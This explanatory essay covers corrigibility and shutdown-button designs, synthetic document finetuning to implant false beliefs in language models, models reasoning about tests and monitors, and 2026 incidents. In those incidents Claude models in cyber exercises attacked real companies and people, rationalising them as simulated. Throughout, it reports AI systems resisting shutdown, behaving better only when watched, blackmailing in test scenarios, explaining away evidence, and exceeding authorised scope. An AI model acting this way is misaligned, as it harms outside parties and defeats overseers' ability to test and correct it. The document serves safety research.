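| Let a failing button fail | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary robot disables a working button because doing so yields 95 instead of 80. The corrected robot leaves the button alone because it would lose 5 and gain nothing by disabling it. But neither robot will give up 1 to repair a button that is about to fail. The corrected robot makes the same choices as an ordinary robot that is certain the button will never work.

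Armstrong had in mind an event whose probability the AI can't change, such as a quantum measurement, but whether people press a shutdown button depends partly on what the AI does. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) adapted the correction to this case. They proved that their agent pursues its shutdown goals once someone presses the button, and that until then it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press it.

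A fixed reward for shutting down would be simpler, but Soares and colleagues show that it can give the agent a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. If the reward is too low, the agent will use resources to prevent a shutdown. If it is too high, the agent will try to cause one, perhaps by doing enough harm to make people press the button. The correction avoids both problems because it changes with the agent's prospects.

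However, the corrected agent won't give up anything to stay controllable. Suppose it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, with slightly more effort. It won't do so, even if its shutdown goals treat a runaway crane as a disaster, because the correction rises by exactly as much as the runaway crane lowers the value of a shutdown. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's later version avoids this fault but still makes the agent act as if it had incorrect beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

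The corrected agent can also have a reason to press its own button. In one example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent evaluates each plan on the assumption that the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to acting destructively after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

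### Planning in an altered world

An agent that assumed the button did nothing, instead of assuming that it stayed unpressed, would have no use for the arm. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds agents on this assumption:

1. The agent learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, as accurately as it can.
2. It uses these predictions to construct a planning world, with one deliberate difference from reality. In the planning world, pressing the stop button doesn't stop the agent.
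3. It works out the best policy for the planning world.
4. It follows this policy in the real world until someone presses the button. A separate rule then makes it do nothing.

This is like the robot whose route planner never reads its correct bridge survey, except that here the engineers intended it. Holtman notes that an agent could also learn to predict its own behaviour, including that it will stop when someone presses the button. The planner never uses such predictions, so the agent could know that the button works and still have no direct reason to protect itself from it.

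Other false assumptions can serve other purposes. One of Holtman's agents plans as if the world will end after a fixed number of steps, so it never starts a scheme that would benefit it only after that. Another has a terminal through which people can correct its goals. An ordinary agent with such a terminal might be able to make ten paperclips, worth ten points, or give itself a new goal that awards an enormous score for doing nothing. It would choose the new goal, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent plans as if its present goal will never change, so it sees no value in a new goal and makes the paperclips.

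The false assumption removes only the direct reason to interfere. An agent that makes paperclips might still dismantle the terminal for its metal. It may also predict, correctly, that people who think they can stop it are less likely to give in to its threats. If it found threats useful, it could then have a reason to block access to the button, even though the button does nothing in its plans. The planner also has no more reason than Armstrong's agent to keep the button working. Holtman accepts that no single mechanism can remove all the risk and recommends several independent ones.

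### Acting as if a claim were true

None of these agents has to believe anything false. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with bets on a coin. An agent that is certain of tails will bet against heads at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair will accept the same bets if it gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because then its bets matter only when the coin lands tails. In general, for an event Z that the agent can't influence, acting as if Z were impossible produces the same behaviour as having accurate beliefs and the reward

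R′ = c if Z happens, and R′ = R if it doesn't,

where R is the original reward and c is any constant. This is the same trade between probability and utility that made it impossible to read the maintenance agents' beliefs from their service contracts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone who has one. People check only 1 per cent of its decisions, so it earns the most by giving everybody a wristband. If its rewards count only when somebody checks, it acts as if every decision were checked and gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults, although it still correctly estimates that 1 per cent of decisions are checked.

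The difference between acting as if something is true and believing it matters as soon as anyone uses the agent's knowledge for another purpose. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will mislead anyone who relies on its forecasts, and the first head will contradict its belief. Neither problem arises if the agent knows the coin is fair and only acts as if it will land tails.

### Training a model to believe something false

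Language models have no explicit reward formula or separate planner that engineers could correct in these ways, so researchers have tried to change the models' beliefs. The most successful method so far is synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated texts that all take a chosen claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant claims such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure had four steps:

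1. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.
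4. They trained a chat model to predict the text of all these documents token by token, as in its original training, but did not train it to produce the marker.

Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one of 24 false claims at a time. Varied documents were important because models trained only on paraphrases of the original description could repeat the claim but were much worse at using it elsewhere. How realistic the documents looked made little difference.

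Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that take less compute. In one, they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the best. In the other, they edited the model's weights directly to replace one association with another. They judged how deep a belief was by three properties.

| Property | Example of a test | Prompting | Editing weights | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
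| Generality | Write software for a smart oven | Good | Poor | Good |
| Resistance to challenge | Debate the claim with another model for four turns | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Internal representation | Apply a standard truth probe | Good | Poor | Good |

Good results in the table exclude the least plausible claims, which every method had trouble implanting.

The generality tests included tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. One model had been taught that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, it built the supposed effect into the code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. To test whether the beliefs resisted challenge, Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. This barely changed the answers of models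 trained on synthetic documents, but greatly weakened the effect of prompts.

The standard truth probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and searched for any direction in the activations that separated the false from the true. The resulting probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because a probe could have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which included words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did.

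### Plausible claims and absurd ones

The results depended heavily on how well a claim fitted the model's earlier training. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts a great deal of physics, while nothing in the training data contradicted the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false version explained close to 60 per cent of the variation in most measures of success.

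Although the inverse cube law is implausible, the model trained on it used it to solve physics problems, and the law influenced its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to find the errors in a text that assumed the law, it identified the law as false. The model's belief held only in some situations, much as the taxi networks mastered only some streets.

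Truth probes and the other tests can therefore disagree. Persuasive prompts changed the standard probes' readings but didn't produce a belief that survived scrutiny. A model may represent a claim as true during a conversation because the prompt presents it as true, then drop the claim as soon as it has reason to doubt the prompt.

### Pretending and role-play

To test whether the trained models were only pretending, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary copy of Llama to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the models trained on synthetic documents passed both tests.

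Slocum and colleagues also tried to train the model only to pretend that a claim was true. When every training conversation began with an instruction to pretend, the model didn't believe the claim once they removed the instruction. A notice at the top of every document saying that its content was false had much less effect. It weakened belief only in the least plausible claims, although the model could easily recognise the notice if asked about it. They suggest that an instruction to pretend makes training change the part of the model used for role-play instead of the part normally used for telling the truth.

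The June 2026 study *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested whether playing a character changes a model's representation of truth. It used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin. A model playing Darwin should affirm that an invisible aether carries light waves, as scientists of his time believed. Prompts alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time but barely changed its truth representation. The next table compares three kinds of training on the same model. The probe scale runs from 0 for a typical false statement to 1 for a typical true one.

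| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions answered in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training in a character's values and outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims in the first two rows are false beliefs from the character's time. The third row is about emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious. The probe score in that row covers only false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators. The other two figures in the row also cover neutral claims and other harmful ones. The rows therefore don't compare the same beliefs, but they show that similar-looking behaviour can accompany very different internal changes.

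The models trained on 300 answers defended 65 per cent of the true beliefs of a character's time but only 14 per cent of the false ones. They often gave up a false belief while staying in character, so they seem to have retained information about which of the character's opinions were correct. The longer character training had a stronger effect, making models 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern truths.

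These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that prompts could change truth-probe readings, because the prompts were different. Slocum and colleagues used prompts written to convince the model of one claim. The role-play prompts asked it to speak as somebody who held many outdated beliefs, and a model can play Darwin, for example, without receiving any new evidence for the aether.

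### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every false claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special section of its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put the relevant claim in that section before each document. They then tested the model, usually a version of Qwen3-8B, on claims it had not seen in training.

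The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on a single claim. It did less well on practical tasks, where it often cited the prompt.

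Some of the improvement reflects what the model mentions rather than what it accepts. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the claim in 30 per cent of its responses, but did so without naming the source in only 8 per cent. Training on 40 claims raised these figures to 57 and 32 per cent.

The beliefs were also weaker when a user challenged them. In one test, the user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model held on to claims more often than an ordinary model with the same prompt, but less often than models trained on a single claim. Further training, which rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning their source, made it more resistant to pushback, but still less resistant than the single-claim models. That training also makes the belief rate harder to trust, because a model could earn the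 reward by hiding its source without believing the claim any more than before.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden doubt using a method that translates activations from the middle of the network into words. In the original model, a false claim produced words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained models, false claims in the special section produced these words about as rarely as true ones did. This is good evidence that the models weren't internally labelling the claims as false, though they could have represented doubt in some other way.

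### Whether isolated falsehoods last

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a general reasoner will correct an isolated false belief because it conflicts with everything else the reasoner knows. The delivery robot might notice that lorries cross the bridge every day and that inspectors leave it open, and might calculate that the bridge can bear the load. The better it reasoned, the sooner it would correct its map. If Yudkowsky is right, a safety measure that depends on a false belief will fail in the most capable systems, which need it most.

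The experiments support part of this. The claims that conflicted most with a model's other knowledge were the hardest to implant and the easiest to remove. Editing a model's weights one association at a time, which comes closest to inserting an isolated falsehood, didn't produce a coherent belief. This may be partly because the editing method works poorly on complicated claims.

However, a contradiction doesn't determine which belief will change. Synthetic documents surround a false claim with invented evidence, and the models trained on them used this evidence to defend the claim in debates. Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A model's related beliefs may therefore change to fit a false one, although training on so much invented text could alone explain this decline.

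Slocum and colleagues tested whether more reasoning repairs a false belief. They implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, told it to look for contradictions, and varied how long it reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one response, the model recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still decided on 450°F. It changed its mind during at most 10 per cent of its reasoning on any of the claims. It mostly switched from the false version to the true one for the least plausible claims, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict, but mostly from true to false for more plausible ones.

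Across several families of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed the same six false claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, also had the strongest false beliefs in its family. Knowing about the method didn't help models resist the claims, even when Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning.

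These results are strong evidence that general ability alone doesn't remove a plausible falsehood, but much weaker evidence about a reasoner that routinely checks its own beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe, and that future training may change this. Their reasoning test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that, so we can't tell from it what a model would discover in hours of productive work. The models tested also matter. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and Sutradhar and Roger, who used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, expect that more capable models could be better at noticing when a claim in the prompt conflicts with their knowledge.

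Armstrong's and Holtman's designs avoid the argument in its original form, because the agent's learned model can be accurate, leaving nothing to repair. But the correction itself is vulnerable if the agent can modify its own program. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent with one kind of correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest making the correction very slightly too generous, which would give the agent a small reason to keep it.

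The experiments mostly implanted beliefs about cakes, golfers and physics, which have little to do with the model itself. A false belief that the shutdown button doesn't work, or that nobody is running a test, would be about the model's own situation, and the model might encounter evidence against it during every task. Sutradhar and Roger tried some claims of this kind, but they measured only whether the model's behaviour changed and do not say that the model believed the claims.

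## False beliefs about the system's own situation

Suppose the delivery robot slows down near schools only when it believes that inspectors are following it. Inspectors follow it throughout its trials, so its record is perfect. On its first day without them, it will speed past the school if it notices that they have gone, but slow down if it wrongly believes they are still there. Its good behaviour depends on this situation belief, whether or not the belief is true.

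Tests can badly misjudge such a system. Let t be the share of occasions on which the system believes it is in a test, m₁ its rate of harmful behaviour on those occasions, and m₀ its rate on all others. The overall rate is

m = t · m₁ + (1 − t) · m₀.

Suppose m₁ is 1 per cent and m₀ is 20 per cent. If the system suspects a test 95 per cent of the time in the laboratory, its developers will measure a rate of about 2 per cent. If it suspects a test only 5 per cent of the time in ordinary use, the rate there will be about 19 per cent, although the system hasn't changed.

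A belief that the environment isn't real can do harm more directly, since a system may see no reason to avoid an injury it thinks nobody will suffer. But a system might also adopt this belief to excuse something it was going to do anyway. Changing the belief should change the action if the belief caused it, but a system that only used the belief as an excuse will carry on regardless or return to the belief whenever it needs it.

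### Reasoning about graders and monitors

In March 2026 OpenAI described how models come to reason about tests and monitors during training. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or watched "metagaming", after the term for using outside knowledge when playing a tabletop game. The study followed OpenAI's model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned that the task might be an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also became more common in capability tests.

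Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, reasoning about the evaluation increased over training when the prompt said that a score above a threshold would block the model's release, but not when it said that a score below the threshold would.

Metagaming did not make o3 behave better during this period, since harmful or dishonest actions stayed about as common. Later training had mixed effects. In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples to 2.7 in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 per cent to 0.7. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In the test with the score threshold,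 metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8.

OpenAI's main concern is that, after release, a model that behaves well because it expects a monitor to catch it may behave badly wherever it thinks there is no monitor, for example when it works for a customer who keeps few records. The study doesn't show how much of o3's good behaviour depends on such beliefs. Written metagaming appeared in only about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

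A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what it is for. OpenAI gives the example of a model that identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it must follow every instruction to pass, including a dangerous one.

### Gemini's tests, puzzles and simulations

In a 2026 study of the language model Gemini, Google DeepMind found that Gemini's behaviour varied with what it thought an artificial scenario was for. The study used three sets of scenarios. The first contained 40 workplace tasks in which the goal conflicted with ethics, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an audit when some of the data were missing. In the second, Gemini had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, on a computer where it could cheat by opening the file that held the answer. In the third, Gemini played a company's AI system that was about to be wiped and could prevent this by blackmailing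 an executive. A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged whether Gemini thought the scenario was artificial and, if so, what kind of situation it thought it was in.

Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it clearly recognised a scenario as artificial as it did overall. But it behaved better than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. In one response, it called the blackmail scenario a classic puzzle and described blackmail as the solution.

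This is a correlation, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of causation. The scenarios that look most like puzzles may also be the ones where cheating is easiest. Gemini might also choose an action first and then describe the scenario to suit it. The researchers think this is unlikely, because most alignment tests judge actions and not reasons, so an excuse would not help Gemini. But Gemini could make excuses without trying to persuade a grader, if it had learned to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Some of its responses would fit this explanation. In one, it identified "a classic AI ethics test", wondered whether there was an ethical trap, and then manipulated the data anyway while admiring how clever the puzzle was.

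The causal evidence is better for Claude. The DeepMind researchers cite tests of a Claude Opus model that misbehaved less when it mentioned being in an evaluation, and misbehaved more after an intervention on its activations made such thoughts rarer. If models behave better when they recognise a safety test and worse when they think they are in a game, a developer can't treat the rate of misbehaviour in a test as either a minimum or a maximum for the rate in use.

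### Real computers in a simulated exercise

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake and took the real world for an exercise. Developers test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic was running challenges built by an outside company, without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were accidentally connected to the internet.

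| Model | What it did | What it said about the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | They were simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's systems | They belonged to a sealed replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company and altered some of it | They were real but part of the exercise |
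| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read personal information | They were part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the first three incidents. It accepted that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real.

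In September Anthropic revised this account, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The fourth incident had come to light in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions.

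The new account relied partly on resampling, which means rerunning a model many times from one point in a recorded transcript, often after an edit, to see what the edit changes. Researchers also paused the transcripts to question the models, and examined the models' activations.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, wide access for its own investigation. METR had not published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assesses a different document and is based only on that document.

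### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Early on, Mythos 5 noticed signs that the software registry was real, and reasoned that publishing malicious code on the real registry would not be acceptable. It then wrongly decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When security scanners later installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

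To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies classed 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning treated the evidence as real for 1 per cent of actions, described it as simulated for 72 per cent, and didn't address the question for the other 27 per cent.

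The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, although even when the original did give an answer, it chose "real" less than 2 per cent of the time. The copies also lacked the original instructions, which said there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has good reason to read ambiguous signs differently, but this reason weakens as signs of the real internet accumulate. Suppose the instructions make a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each independent sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven signs, the real internet is the more likely explanation, because 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 99. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions without systematically testing whether its surroundings were real.

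Mythos 5's answers to questions are harder to explain as honest trust in the instructions. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and close to zero when it published the package, although it had kept seeing signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

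Anthropic's most direct test of whether the belief caused Mythos 5's actions was to change the evidence. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added realistic details, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took the next step of the plan in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the new details.

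Whether this shows that the belief was only an excuse depends on how much the added details changed what Mythos 5 believed. When Anthropic asked the model after these reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might 17 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the added details, a difference within the margin of error. The details may have led the model to mention a possibility that it still considered remote. The belief was probably more than an excuse, because when the researchers inserted a line stating that the computer was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

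The belief therefore had some influence, but Mythos 5 required near certainty before it would stop. A careful agent would not. If r is the probability that the target is real, H the harm done if it is, and b the benefit of going ahead, the agent should continue only if

r · H < b.

If harming strangers is 100 times as bad as failing the exercise, the agent should stop once the probability that its target is real is above 1 per cent. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put that probability at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most, though it had learned nothing new about the target. Across all the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers challenged it in the same way, it switched to complete certainty that everything was simulated 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent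 of the time. In these exchanges the model changed its belief to fit its plan, as people do when they make excuses.

Part of the problem may be a tendency to continue. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when it was reminded immediately before its next action that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A false belief about the internet can't explain this decline, because the reminder applied whether the internet was real or simulated.

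### A model that stopped once

The internal research model took the question more seriously. After its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, the model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. Security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store seemed to be missing and some replies came back suspiciously fast. The model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet and attacked a neighbouring system that it took for another contestant's target. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

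Anthropic reran the transcript from the moment of recognition and followed each rerun for up to ten actions. The model stopped attacking in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so the decision that reassured Anthropic in July may have been lucky. The model might have stopped eventually in the others. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would still be attacking after 100 more actions in about 57 per cent of those reruns. If instead the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

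The model backed off in every rerun when the researchers made its reasoning begin with a statement that the situation was real, in none when it began with a statement that the internet was simulated, and in 14 per cent when the opening was neutral. Inserted words are not the same as a belief, and a model may simply continue in line with them. But the researchers also changed the evidence without altering the reasoning, by replacing the real company's name with a fictional one, and the rate of backing off fell from 5.5 per cent to zero.

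These results suggest that the belief caused this model's actions, and that the fault was in how it formed the belief. The model behaved well once it had concluded that a target was real, but real evidence seldom led it to that conclusion. Separate copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence from its investigation to be signs of a real internet, whereas the model had judged 31 per cent that way in its reasoning at the time. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model decided in 75 per cent of the replays that the internet was simulated.

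The need to finish the exercise probably influenced that decision. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. In another set of reruns, where the model saw only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, it never attacked but always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Unlike Mythos 5, it was frank about its bias. When asked whether it had explained away unwelcome results, it admitted this at least in part every time, and in 28 per cent of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

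### Right about reality, wrong about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 had failed to find the flag on its proper target when it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the website and its users were real. When Anthropic asked whether the company was a real business, the model answered yes 89 per cent of the time. But 75 per cent of the time it said it was authorised to enter the company's systems. The model thought the company most likely had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

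Anthropic reran the transcript with different kinds of evidence added.

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or user data (%) | Altered data, tried to get around a login, or scanned for weaknesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0 | 0 |

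More proof that the company was real made no clear difference, as one would expect if Opus 4.7 already believed it was. The notices forbidding access made a large difference, so the attack seems to have depended on the model's belief that it had permission. However, such a notice is an order as well as evidence, and the model may have obeyed it without changing its mind about the organisers' arrangement. A document showing that the company had never heard of the exercise would test the belief without giving an order.

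The belief was also very weakly held. The model questioned its authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, but when the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission. One such question would have been enough to correct the belief, but Opus 4.7 rarely asked it, much as the delivery robot keeps its false belief about the bridge because it never looks.

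The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake under different pressure. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but another fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times later. It never described the internet as simulated in its reasoning, and it considered that the machines might belong to outsiders in only 1 per cent of that reasoning, all at about the same point. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others.

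### Signs of doubt in the activations

The models' text can't settle whether they were sincerely mistaken or hiding what they knew, so Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5 with two tools. One measures how closely a pattern of activation resembles the average pattern that comes before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, patterns linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text, although the model had written no such words.

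The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the tool described the environment as real. For example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the tool described a real one as having loaded.

Anthropic considers these readings weak evidence. The autoencoder can invent content, and the other tool gives only a score for a single word. Judging the 19 per cent would also require knowing how often the autoencoder describes a simulated environment as real. In 4 per cent of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing any harm, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions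 may just be accurate summaries of the text.

The tool found consistent signs of rationalisation in the internal model at only one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was still constructing reasons to continue. At other points, the readings of the model's reasoning showed no hidden belief that the environment was real. The readings therefore support the view that the internal model was mostly sincere, but they leave open whether Mythos 5 was.

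### Saying that it would do harm, and doing it

A separate incident in July involved the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called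 the model's behaviour severe.

In November 2026 the institute published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Long tasks exceed a model's memory, so software regularly condenses the work so far into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

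With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

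If these models had acted because they believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped them. But the answers and the actions came from separate runs, and a direct question makes a model consider something it may never consider while working. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These models can state the right belief when asked but often don't use it when they act, like the robot whose route planner never reads its correct bridge survey.

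*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar gap in robot control, without any confusion about permission. It gave six models household and laboratory tasks in which an innocent instruction would cause harm, such as putting a knife down when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The models acted unsafely in 14 per cent of cases when they only had to say what a robot should do, and in 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came entirely from the three models with public weights. In 73 per cent of unsafe episodes across all settings, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted.

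### Evidence of motivated reasoning

When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

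The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning shaped by the desired conclusion. They point out that every invalid argument they saw supported the conclusion that let the model continue. This is weak evidence on its own, because the maintainer really was a person. Sound arguments were available for that conclusion, and even an honest reasoner who reached the wrong one would have had to rely on bad arguments. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so inability can't be the reason. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without evidence to justify the change, much as it did in Anthropic's incident.

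All these experiments took place in simulations, so any model that suspected it was in a simulation was right. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's reconstruction of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. This matches Gemini's worse behaviour in apparent simulations and is ambiguous in the same way, because the belief may have come first or the model may have adopted it to permit the action.

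The institute also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges in which they could attack an unrelated outsider.

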